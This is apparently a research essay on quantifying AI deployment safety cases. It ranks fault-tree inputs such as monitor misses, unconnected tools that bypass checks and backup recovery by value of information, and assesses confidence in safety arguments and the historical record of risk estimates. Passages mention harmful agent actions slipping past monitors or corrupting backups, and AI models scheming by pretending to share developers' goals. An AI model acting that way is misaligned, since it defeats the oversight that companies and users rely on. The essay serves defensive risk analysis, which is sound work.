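| Input | Fussell-Vesely | Share of variance | Value of perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.33 | 72% | $250,000 |
| R | 1.00 | 10% | $145,000 |
| H | 0.66 | 2% | $50,000 |
| M | 0.66 | Under 1% | $20,000 |

R accounts for a seventh as much of the variance as L, but learning R is worth more than half as much as learning L. Much of the variance from L comes from very high values, and the company would refuse to deploy whether L is 20% or 60%. R has a narrower range, but the break-even point is close to the middle of it, so new information about R would often change the decision.

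Learning both L and R would be worth about $290,000, less than the $395,000 sum of their separate values, because learning one often settles the decision. These values are upper limits on what any real test could be worth, since no test gives perfect knowledge. But the company only needs to know whether L is above or below 2.4%, and about 125 realistic harmful attempts without a failure would support an upper limit of 2.4% with 95% confidence.

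Evidence is usually most valuable when deploying and not deploying have similar expected value. If the agent saved $3 million a year, the company would deploy it without further evidence. Learning the true value of L would then be worth about $100,000, because there is a 4% chance that L is high enough to make deployment a mistake. Learning R would be worth less than $2,000, and learning H or M would be worth almost nothing.

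These figures treat the two attempts a year as known, but the company only assumes this number. The four classic measures also leave it out, because it isn't a basic event in the tree. Suppose the company gives it a median of 2 and an error factor of 10. Its mean then rises to 5.3 attempts a year, and the expected loss rises to $2.8 million. Learning L alone would be worth nothing, because even if L were zero, the expected loss would be $1.3 million and the company would not deploy. Learning the number of attempts would be worth about $270,000. If that number were close to two, learning L would become valuable again.

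The calculation assumes that a chance of losing $200 million is no worse than its expected cost. A company would put a higher cost on that chance if the loss would bankrupt it. Many organisations set a limit on the probability of harm instead of weighing costs. For instance, Borgonovo and Cillo mention that NASA requires the chance of losing a crew to be below one in 1,000. A company with such a limit can ask how likely new evidence is to move its estimated probability of harm across the limit, without putting a price on the harm.

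### A procedure for choosing what to study

The company can combine these methods in six steps:

1. **Screen with wide ranges.** List every input, including the number of attempts and any dependence between safeguards, and give each the widest range that anyone on the panel can defend. Drop those that barely move the result even at the ends of their ranges.
2. **Rank the rest.** Calculate Sobol indices or, if the company can state its costs and benefits, the value of learning each input.
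3. **Check the ranking.** Repeat the calculation with other distributions and with inputs that vary together.
4. **Compare value with cost.** Estimate what each test would cost and how much of the uncertainty it would remove.
5. **Run the best test.**
6. **Update and repeat.** Put the result into the model and calculate the ranking again, because one result can change the value of every other test.

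In SaferAI's cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues did not ask experts how AI would change attack steps that already succeeded more than 85% of the time. The probability of success at such a step can rise by a factor of 1.18 at most, so AI assistance could add little to the risk there. Skipping these steps saves expert time, but it is safe only if the estimates that put them above 85% are well supported.

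Murray and colleagues suggest two ways to rank the remaining inputs. One is a sensitivity analysis that shows which parameter's uncertainty contributes most to the upper limit on the risk. The other is to find the disagreement between experts that most affects the result. In the company's panel, for example, the best guesses for L ranged from 0.3% to 5%, which would put the chance of permanent loss anywhere from 0.0011 to 0.0035. In its report on the cyberattack models, SaferAI says one reason to publish detailed estimates is that experts can then see exactly where they disagree.

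The third step matters in the example because the company chose a lognormal distribution for L, but its panel's answers fit a triangular distribution about as well. With a triangular distribution from 0.1% to 10% and a peak at 1%, L's share of the variance falls to 34% and R's rises to 48%, so R replaces L in first place. Learning L would be worth about $71,000 and learning R about $81,000. H and M still matter much less, and learning H would be worth less than $1,000. The company can therefore be fairly confident that it should study L and R before H and M, but its evidence doesn't settle whether L or R should come first.

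Dependence can also change the order. If the company has tested the reviewer only on ordinary actions, it doesn't know how often the reviewer misses what the monitor has missed, and the chance of permanent loss could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0055, a range about as wide as the one for L. Recovery could matter even more. If the company didn't know whether actions that get past the checks also tend to corrupt the backups, R could be as high as 100% for those actions, and the chance of permanent loss could reach 0.03. To estimate H and R, the company would then need evidence about how the failures are related, which longer tests of each safeguard on its own would not provide.

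Jackson and colleagues recommend a similar check for AI risk models generally, which is to test whether the ranking of inputs by Shapley value stays the same when the experts' estimates change. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the analyst could add the inputs, so it divides the effects of interactions among them. A stable ranking shows that the model is at least consistent with itself, but Jackson and colleagues add that it doesn't guarantee that the model represents the real risk.

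They also think that several rough models can be more useful than one detailed model. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage but rank two interventions in the same order, and that may be enough to choose between the interventions. The same seems true of choosing what to test. The company doesn't need an accurate value of information for each input if every reasonable model ranks the same two inputs highest.

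Suppose an audit of the agent's tools and logs would cost $40,000, a set of recovery drills $60,000, and a longer test of the monitor $30,000. The monitor test costs more than perfect knowledge of M is worth, so the company can rule it out. The audit is the best first choice under the lognormal distribution, where it costs about a sixth of what perfect knowledge of L is worth. Under the triangular distribution, both the audit and the drills could be worth their cost, but only if they removed most of the uncertainty.

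Suppose the audit shows that L is very close to 0.5%. The expected yearly loss falls to about $0.6 million, and the company decides to deploy. The value of learning R drops from $145,000 to about $17,000, which is much less than the drills would cost. If the company had used the first ranking to plan all its tests, it would have wasted most of the money it spent on them.

Before paying for any test, the company should also check whether it could fix the problem instead. Connecting every tool to the monitor and the reviewer would reduce L to nearly zero and the expected loss to $0.49 million a year. Deploying the agent would then have an expected gain of about $510,000 a year, roughly twice the value of learning L. If the work cost much less than that, it would be a better use of money than finding out how dangerous the gap is. The company would still have to confirm that it had not overlooked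 any tool.

### Which inputs rank high for AI systems

No published work seems to rank the inputs to a real AI deployment's safety case by value of information. L ranks first in the company's example largely because of an invented error factor, so the example is not evidence about other systems. Research on AI risk does suggest some inputs to examine first.

The rate of harmful attempts has the most direct support as the input that needs the most evidence. Murray and colleagues expect quantities to deserve attention before probabilities, and the experts in SaferAI's cyberattack study disagreed more about quantities. In the bowtie study of losing control of AI, the initial likelihoods of the six threats affected the result most, changing it by 36% to 40% in either direction. Techniques for keeping AI aligned changed it by about 10%, international governance and shutdown mechanisms by 5% to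 6%, and access controls by about 4%. But the researchers varied all six likelihoods at once and only one access-control input, so part of the difference comes from the number of inputs varied together.

The rate of attempts should also rank high for a single company's agent, though this is an inference from these results rather than a finding. Every expected loss is proportional to the rate, and a company deploying its first agent may not know the rate to within a factor of ten. The company can learn something about it from a sandbox, but outsiders' attempts to misuse the agent depend on how attractive a target the company is.

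It is less certain that shared failures need the most evidence. Jackson and colleagues expect an attacker's advantages to occur together too, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But the study of chemical safety records showed that a large correlation doesn't always have a large effect on the result. For the company's two checks, the effect could be as large as that of L. It therefore makes sense to include the dependence in the first screen and drop it only if it has little effect on the result.

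Routes that bypass the safeguards are harder to rank, because an importance measure can only rank what is in the model. If the analyst had forgotten the unconnected tools, L would have had no importance, and the ranking of the other three inputs would still have looked stable. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that many current AI risk models may give only lower limits on the risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. This expert judgement concerns models of large-scale misuse, so applying it to a company's agent is an inference. Even so, a search for overlooked tools and permissions may take less effort than another round of tests, and it can add a cut set that no test of the known safeguards would reveal.

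The last candidate is the difference between tests and real use. Jackson and colleagues say that current evaluations, often run under controlled and simplified conditions, don't measure some of what risk models need, such as how attackers adapt. They don't estimate how much this gap adds to the uncertainty of any particular model.

If failure probabilities are higher in use than in tests, the effect on the company's result could be very large because several inputs would change at once. A ranking that varies one input at a time would miss this combined effect. If only R were twice as high in use as in tests, the chance of permanent loss would double. Doubling M or H alone would raise it by about two-thirds, and doubling L alone by a third. Doubling all four would raise it from 0.00149 to 0.0098, a factor of 6.6.

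The company can include the gap in its ranking by adding, as another input, a factor that multiplies every rate taken from tests. If this factor ranks high, more sandbox trials of the same kind won't help. The company would learn more by running a small pilot with frequent, isolated backups and comparing the failure rates with its predictions.

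## How much confidence does the argument itself deserve?

The risk figure in a safety case is the probability of harm if the case's argument is sound. When that figure is very low, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the argument is wrong. Safety engineers have proposed formulas for measuring confidence in an argument, but there is little evidence that the results are accurate. So far, the formulas have been more useful for finding weak points in an argument than for deciding how much to trust it as a whole.

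### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose an analyst puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and in that case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then

(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the analyst's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. A more detailed analysis that lowered the analyst's figure to one in a billion would barely change the total.

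Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the general formula as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk assessment gives only P(X | A), the probability of the harm X given that the argument is sound (A). It can allow for errors in some of its parts, but allowing for an error in the whole argument would require another argument, which could also be wrong.

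Allowing for a flawed argument matters less for ordinary risks. The company's fault tree gives about 0.003 permanent losses a year. If there is a 10% chance that the argument behind the tree is seriously flawed, and a serious flaw would raise the yearly figure to 0.05, the overall figure is about 0.0077, or about two and a half times the original. If the company has already added a leak term for unknown causes, it has counted part of this risk, and counting that part again would overstate the total.

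To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues divide it into its theory, its model and its calculations. The company's theory includes the assumption that measured failure rates predict future ones. Its model is the tree, which assumes, for instance, that a blocked agent gives up. If the company is 98% confident in the theory, 93% confident in the model given the theory, and 99% confident in the calculations, it should be about 90% confident in the argument.

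The history of science gives a rough idea of how common errors are. One statistical model estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results had errors, mostly in rounding or copying. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. These error rates don't carry over directly to a fault tree for an AI agent, but such trees are much newer than nuclear physics was in 1954. A company that put the chance of a serious flaw in its tree at one in 1,000 would therefore need a very good reason.

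P(X | not A) is usually even harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. In 1999, physicists put the risk that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of a flaw 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. When they corrected for this, the limit on the risk fell to one in a trillion per year.

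An operating record can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the argument, though no such record exists for a new kind of catastrophe. If 1,000 similar companies had used the same agent for a year without a permanent loss, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3% per company per year on the risk of such a loss, even if every fault tree was wrong.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for risks in general, an error in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but a risk estimated at one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. They suggest adding independent arguments to address the worry that no argument could ever be good enough, since every argument might be wrong. If one has a 1% chance of being flawed and another has a 10% chance, the chance that both are flawed is one in 1,000. Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider.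 They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, and separately that the survival of dense stars showed that black holes could not consume the Earth quickly even if they didn't evaporate.

### Carrying confidence up an argument

A safety case usually has too many parts for anyone to judge its soundness in one step. Assessors can instead estimate their confidence in each piece of evidence and calculate their confidence in the claims it supports. Suppose a claim rests on ten subclaims, each with 99% confidence. If the subclaims are independent, multiplying gives 90.4% confidence in all ten. However the subclaims are related, the chance that any of them is false is at most the sum of the ten 1% doubts, so confidence in all ten is at least 90% (a Fréchet bound).

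Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations in Assurance 2.0, their method for building and checking safety cases. In December 2025 they withdrew that advice for general use, because the results depend mostly on the number of subclaims. With 100 subclaims, each at 99% confidence, multiplying the confidences gives 37% and adding the doubts gives zero. A company that spelled out all its assumptions would therefore look less safe than one that left most of them out. The calculations also don't account for a subclaim's purpose. A second, independent test of the same thing should raise confidence, but both calculations lower it.

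The new method uses a different rule for each of four relationships between subclaims. The table shows the results of applying these rules and the two old ones to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: they support the same claim in different ways | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| Contained: one covers everything the others do | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
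| Partitioned: each covers a separate part of the problem | Take a weighted average | 86.5% |
| Cumulative: each builds on the one before | Multiply, taking the earlier subclaims as true | 76.1% |
| Old rule | Multiply | 61.2% |
| Old rule | Add the doubts | 55% |

The parts of the partitioned case are weighted 50%, 30% and 20%, according to how much of the concern each accounts for. The cumulative case assumes that the second subclaim is 89% likely if the first is true, and that the third is 95% likely if the first two are.

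In the company's safety case, an audit of the agent's permissions and a search of its logs would be diverse evidence that no tool bypasses the checks. Claims about accidental deletions and deliberate attacks would be partitioned. The claims that staff notice a deletion within an hour and that they can then restore the data would be cumulative. Depending on the rule, the same three starting figures give a doubt in the table ranging from 0.3% to 45%.

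Each step can also have a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the reasoning works. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence calculated for the step by their confidence in the sideclaim. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. But if the assessors are only 90% confident that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, the final confidence is just under 90%.

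This seems too low, because testing alone gave 95%. If the sideclaim concerns only independence, the testing evidence would still apply even if the sideclaim were false. A better estimate would be (0.9 × 99.5%) + (0.1 × 95%), or about 99%.

The rule for partitioned subclaims has the opposite problem. A weighted average is the right probability if the parts are alternatives, only one of which will apply. But if the company's claim requires all three subclaims to be true, its confidence can't be higher than 80%, the figure for the weakest one. The 86.5% in the table is then better understood as the share of the concern that the evidence has removed. If the company uses the result as P(A) in the formula for overall risk, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest in their version of that formula, it would put the chance of a flaw at 13.5% when it is at least 20%.

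### An attempt with an AI safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system cannot enable serious cyberattacks. They used the older rules because the new ones did not exist yet. They started from a published template with eight defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might fail.

A Delphi-style panel made up entirely of language models estimated how likely each defeater was to hold. It consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, which were assigned 40 professional roles, such as economist and policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. Copies whose answers changed least between rounds got the most weight.

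They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, partly because its estimates were less extreme. But calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who answered 40% to every question would be perfectly calibrated if 40% of the events happened.

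The panel gave seven of the eight defeaters a probability between 62% and 73%. These included the concern that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down (67%) and the concern that serious attacks might stay undisclosed (69%). The eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, got 19%. Ten repeated runs gave similar answers. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage of the method, but, as with SaferAI's simulated experts, it doesn't show that the answers are accurate. Because seven of the figures are so close, it isn't clear that the panel could distinguish a serious defeater from a mild one.

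They then calculated confidence in one small part of the argument, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It had three subclaims:

- monitoring detects the attack within one day;
- staff update the safety case within five days;
- the developer takes the model offline within one more day.

Barrett and colleagues assumed confidences between 60% and 90% for the calculation's seven inputs, which included the supporting evidence and sideclaims. The overall confidence was 17% when they multiplied these figures and zero when they added up the doubts instead. For either method to give 95%, every input would need a confidence of about 99.3%. The researchers doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about future events, and a full safety case would have many more inputs.

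The newer rules don't raise the confidence in this argument. Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined it and concluded that its subclaims are cumulative, so multiplying is correct. Their figure is 21.8%, but it leaves out the 80% confidence in the sideclaim that no delay occurs between the three steps. Including that sideclaim brings the result back to 17%. The low result therefore comes from the assumed inputs and the structure of the argument, and a developer would have to improve one or the other to raise it.

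Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are very hard to obtain but that trying to produce them can improve a safety case. For example, to apply the method they had to write down the assumption that a test of the emergency shutdown was realistic. This exposed a defeater, since executives under commercial pressure might not follow the procedure in a real emergency. They base their conclusion on their own judgement of one exercise, and they did not compare the resulting safety case with one written without numbers.

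The numbers were more useful for comparison. Resolving the doubt about detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 20%. A developer could use this to decide what to work on first without believing any of the three figures. Many safety engineers would probably not use the numbers for anything more. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), only one of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a positive opinion of quantitative methods, and 13 had a negative one.

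### Counterexamples to the formulas

The best-known criticism of confidence formulas is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016). They reviewed 12 techniques, repeating each one's published example where they could, then changing the inputs to see whether the answer still made sense. They found implausible results for nine. Two of the others had no worked example they could repeat. They repeated the third's calculations, but its example was not a suitable basis for counterexamples.

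Their counterexamples include the following:

- **A weak subclaim hidden among strong ones.** If 19 subclaims have 99% confidence and one has 1%, their average is still 94%.
- **Arbitrary divisions.** Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If an analyst splits the first into ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although the evidence is the same.
- **An incomplete list of hazards.** One technique gave 89.5% confidence in a system's safety when confidence in the list of hazards was 85%. When confidence in the list fell to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

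Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these problems arise because the techniques use numbers to judge whether an argument is sound. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check the logic and resolve the defeaters, and they calculate confidence only if the argument passes. A subclaim with 1% confidence would fail that check, so nobody would calculate the 94%. Their method also handles the list of hazards more sensibly. It treats the list's completeness as a sideclaim and multiplies confidence in it by confidence in the other subclaims. If the other subclaims have 90% confidence, the result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and almost zero when confidence in the list is 0.01%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example of dividing a claim arbitrarily contrived, because each smaller subclaim would have less evidence behind it and so deserve less confidence.

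The reply about hazards is convincing, but the first reply works only for extreme cases. Suppose the weak subclaim has 70% confidence and the assessors accept it as true. The average confidence across the 20 subclaims is then nearly 98%, even though the chance that all of them are true is at most 70%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that calculating confidence helps assessors notice weak subclaims, which is true if they look at the individual figures. A decision-maker who sees only the average would miss the problem, so a company that uses averages should also report the lowest confidence among the subclaims.

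Another, simpler way to handle arbitrary divisions is to split the original subclaim's weight among the ten smaller ones that replace it, which keeps the result at 72.5%. The weights then have to reflect how much of the risk each part accounts for, and the analyst should set them before seeing the result.

Besides giving counterexamples, Graydon and Holloway looked for evidence that the techniques give trustworthy answers, and found empirical studies of only two. One was an experiment with 31 master's students, and the other was an opinion survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relied on such a technique to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples but provide no study of that kind for their new rules. One test would be to calculate confidence in many old safety arguments and see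 whether those with high scores had fewer serious flaws.

To avoid false precision, *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) lets assessors express their confidence in ordinary words, which a program treats as overlapping ranges. This may make the inputs easier to give, but the results would need the same test.

### Defeaters

Assurance 2.0 relies more on defeaters than on numbers. Barrett and colleagues describe three kinds, which the company's claim that its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions can illustrate:

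- A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as logs from another customer where the same monitor caught only 60%.
- An undermining defeater challenges the evidence. The test software might have recorded crashes as successful blocks.
- An undercutting defeater challenges the step from the evidence to the claim. The planted actions might be easier to recognise than real ones.

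Until the company resolves a defeater, it has to treat the claim the defeater challenges, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported. It can refute the defeater with evidence, or change the system or the argument so that the defeater no longer applies. It can also accept a minor defeater as a residual doubt, but it should keep count of these. Bloomfield and Rushby note that 10 minor warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable when 100 would not be.

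As Leveson's warning suggests, people who write a safety case are badly placed to find its defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore makes a systematic search for defeaters part of the method. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of searching, first by the safety case's authors, then by colleagues who did not work on it, and finally by outsiders. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said it helped that the reviewers did not share the developers' bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

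Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or merely restore it. Probability theory suggests that finding no serious flaw should raise confidence if the search would probably have found one. Suppose the company starts with a 10% chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and reviewers who would find 70% of such flaws find none. The chance of a flaw falls to 0.03/0.93, or about 3%, and the overall risk falls from 0.0077 to about 0.0045 losses a year. If the reviewers would find only 10% of such flaws, the chance of a flaw falls only to 9%.

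In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend judging all evidence this way, by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. They add that a second piece of evidence is worth most when the first gave little reason to expect it. So if one review finds no flaws, a second by people with the same training and checklist is worth less than one by a security specialist who has never seen the argument. The company could estimate how many flaws its reviewers would find by planting some in a copy of the argument, much as SaferAI planted false estimates, though reviewers may find planted flaws more easily than real ones.

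Assessors can't easily tell when to stop searching for doubts. Assurance 2.0 requires "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that assessors have considered every credible doubt and don't expect any that remain to change the decision. Practitioners interviewed by Diemert, Shortt and Weber pointed out that someone can always ask how confident the assessors are in that judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. Engineers can come close to this for a backup server, but nobody understands a large language model that well. The company should therefore expect to resolve more of the doubts about whether its backups work than about what its agent will attempt.

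AI could also make a safety case look better than it is. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that because AI may have written much of a safety case, its coherence is no longer evidence that anyone understands the system. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They designed tests of these abilities for two trial scenarios but have not yet tried them on anyone. The company could start by asking whoever approves the agent to explain, without notes, how giving the agent a new tool would affect the fault tree.

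## Should a deployment decision rest on the number?

A company shouldn't approve a deployment just because a calculated probability falls below a limit. In nuclear power and spaceflight, calculated accident probabilities have sometimes been badly wrong, while the analysis behind them has been better at identifying which accidents to worry about. The probability is still useful, but the company should combine it with firm design requirements and decide before deployment what evidence would lead it to reconsider.

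### The record in other industries

Engineers tried and failed to calculate the chance of a reactor accident long before the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. In 1953, General Electric, which ran the US government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, tried to estimate the probability of a disaster by treating it as a chain of small malfunctions and combining their probabilities. According to Bartel, the company realised within eight months that it could not get realistic figures, partly because none of its statisticians or engineers knew both the reactors and statistics. NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s but later began to move away from them because the numbers were so uncertain.

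The reactor study was a large advance, but critics attacked its unsound comparisons with other risks, incomplete data, flawed calculations and limited peer review, as Wellock recounts. Its press release had claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that their error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The group blamed thin data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. In January 1979, the NRC accepted these findings and said that it did not regard the study's overall figure as reliable.

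The NRC still let its staff use the method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but told them not to base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities. Staff could estimate an absolute probability only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or defend a cautious analysis.

The accident at Three Mile Island two months later supported this distinction. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. But one accident can't validate a whole ranking. The study also judged the risk from tsunamis negligible, because designers of coastal plants had to allow for the largest waves. In 2011, a tsunami overwhelmed the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The study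 covered only American plants, but its reasoning depended on designers knowing how large a wave could be.

The study's absolute figure, one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, is harder to judge. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. In 1982, the same contractor used records of near misses to argue that the study's figures were too low. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, thought this new estimate was 30 times too high.

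Half a century of operation has not settled whether the study's figure of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years was right. American commercial reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one meltdown. If the figure was right, the chance of at least one was 22%. But a single event gives a 95% interval from about one in 200,000 to one in 900 per reactor-year, so the record is consistent with much higher and much lower figures. Worldwide, commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three severe accidents with meltdowns: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At the study's rate, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about 8%. This suggests that the figure was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, but many of those reactors were very different from the ones in the study.

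The space shuttle is a clearer case of a bad estimate. Before the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported both figures. He also reported that a safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that about one in 25 had failed. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million under the managers' estimate and 39% under the engineers'.

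NASA later estimated the risk of losing the shuttle at roughly one in ten for the early flights and about one in 90 for the last ones. The estimate for the early flights is itself uncertain, because a shuttle with a one in ten chance of loss per flight would have had only an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before the *Challenger* accident. The engineers' worries about the O-ring seals were a better guide than any overall probability. Those worries came from inspections and tests rather than a calculated ranking, so the shuttle is only weak evidence that calculated rankings are reliable.

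A better test of rankings is to have several teams assess the same plant. In the European Union's ASSURANCE project, which published its results in 2002, seven teams assessed the same ammonia store. Their estimates of how often the same accidents would happen differed widely, but the teams that used probabilistic methods largely agreed on which accidents ranked highest. Deterministic methods, which put much less weight on likelihood, could produce a completely different ranking. Some of the agreement therefore came from sharing a method, and teams that share a method can also overlook the same things.

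A company could run a small version of this exercise by asking a second team to build a fault tree for its agent without seeing the first team's. If one team estimated 0.003 permanent losses a year and the other 0.03, the company would have good reason to distrust both figures. But if both teams ranked the unconnected tools and the backups highest, it would still know what to work on first.

### The dispute over numbers

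The best argument for numbers is that anyone deciding whether to deploy an AI system has to judge how likely harm is, even if they never write the judgement down. If a company says that it expects less than one permanent loss per century, a reviewer can check the inputs and an operating record can eventually contradict it, whereas a claim that the risk is "acceptably low" is hard to prove wrong. Jackson and colleagues add that numbers let people compare risks across systems, set measurable thresholds and see which disagreements between experts matter most. They also think that building a risk model is useful before anyone fills in the probabilities, because it makes hidden assumptions visible, which is how the company in the example found the unconnected tools.

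In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that some numbers give a false impression of rigour. They write that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only by induction from similar past events, deduction from a trusted model, or subjective judgement. Insurers can use induction because they have records of millions of drivers. Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact because they understand the physics and have records of past impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither suitable past events nor a theory for estimating the probability of human extinction caused by AI. They repeated the argument in 2026, judging that the estimates had become no more rigorous.

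They also have a political objection. A government that restricts the release of open AI models disadvantages people who would benefit from them, so it owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 10% does not provide one.

They object only to basing public policy on forecasts of existential risk, and they accept that these forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They think putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises a panel that collects expert forecasts about AI.

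The objection is much weaker against the company's fault tree than against the bowtie study that put the chance of losing control of AI at 12.8%. The company can measure how often its monitor misses a planted action and deduce how the failures combine. But its range for L, the chance that a harmful action uses an unconnected tool, comes mostly from a panel's judgement, and the company has no validated method for extrapolating from sandbox results to real use. The objection still applies to those parts of the calculation, and if the company wants a regulator to rely on its figure, it should be able to explain them to the people who would bear the risk.

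Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it may be too late to act on an existential risk by the time there is concrete evidence of it. A government that ignores every estimate still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and a decision based on qualitative arguments can be just as hard to check. Their argument strongly supports demanding the reasoning behind a probability, but gives less support for preferring a verbal judgement based on no better evidence.

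The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies that build AI better than top human experts by the end of 2028 will manage in practice to make a "high-assurance" safety case. He puts the chance below 20%. Such a case might have to show that a company's total chance of causing an existential catastrophe is below 0.25%. Companies would need to protect the AI from theft by the most capable governments and have strong evidence that it was not scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Even if unusually good evidence reduced the chance of scheming to 3%, that chance would have to fall by another factor of 12 to reach 0.25%.

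Greenblatt also expects companies that can't make such a case to continue anyway, because a pause long enough to make one would leave them far behind their competitors. In that situation, he prefers ordinary risk analysis, which can reveal danger and help a company choose between safeguards even when nobody can show that the system is safe. OpenAI's delays in 2026 are some evidence that safety concerns can change a company's plans. But one of them, a pause in training models intended for deployment, lasted two weeks, while Greenblatt has in mind pauses of years.

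Feakins and colleagues put less weight on the final number and want risk management to continue throughout a system's life. They recommend established practices such as keeping a hazard log, which records each hazard and who must deal with it, and naming a "risk owner", who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for general-purpose AI.

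Feakins and colleagues also point out a problem with multiplying probability by severity. If human extinction is treated as infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, so the calculation gives the same result for a good safeguard and a useless one. British safety regulation instead requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A risk owner must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This still requires some estimate of how much each measure would help, so Feakins and colleagues' approach changes how a company uses numbers more than it removes the need for them.

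Participants in the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suspected that many AI risk models give only lower limits on the risk. If so, thresholds are especially difficult to apply, because a lower limit can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough. A company could still use such a model to find the main pathways to harm or to compare safeguards.

Nuclear regulation had the same problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, criticised American plants' risk assessments for considering only damage to the reactor core, although used fuel in storage pools was also a serious hazard. It also complained that the NRC required plant owners to do the calculations but set no minimum standards for them. Two plants could therefore report different probabilities because their analysts had made different choices.

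The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. Jackson and colleagues note that this isn't possible for catastrophes that have not occurred, and that the models exist partly to prevent the events that would validate them. They suggest checking parts of a risk model instead. For example, researchers could give novice hackers an AI model, measure how much it helps them with a task, and compare the result with the risk model's estimate. A good match would support that estimate but not the overall structure of the risk model.

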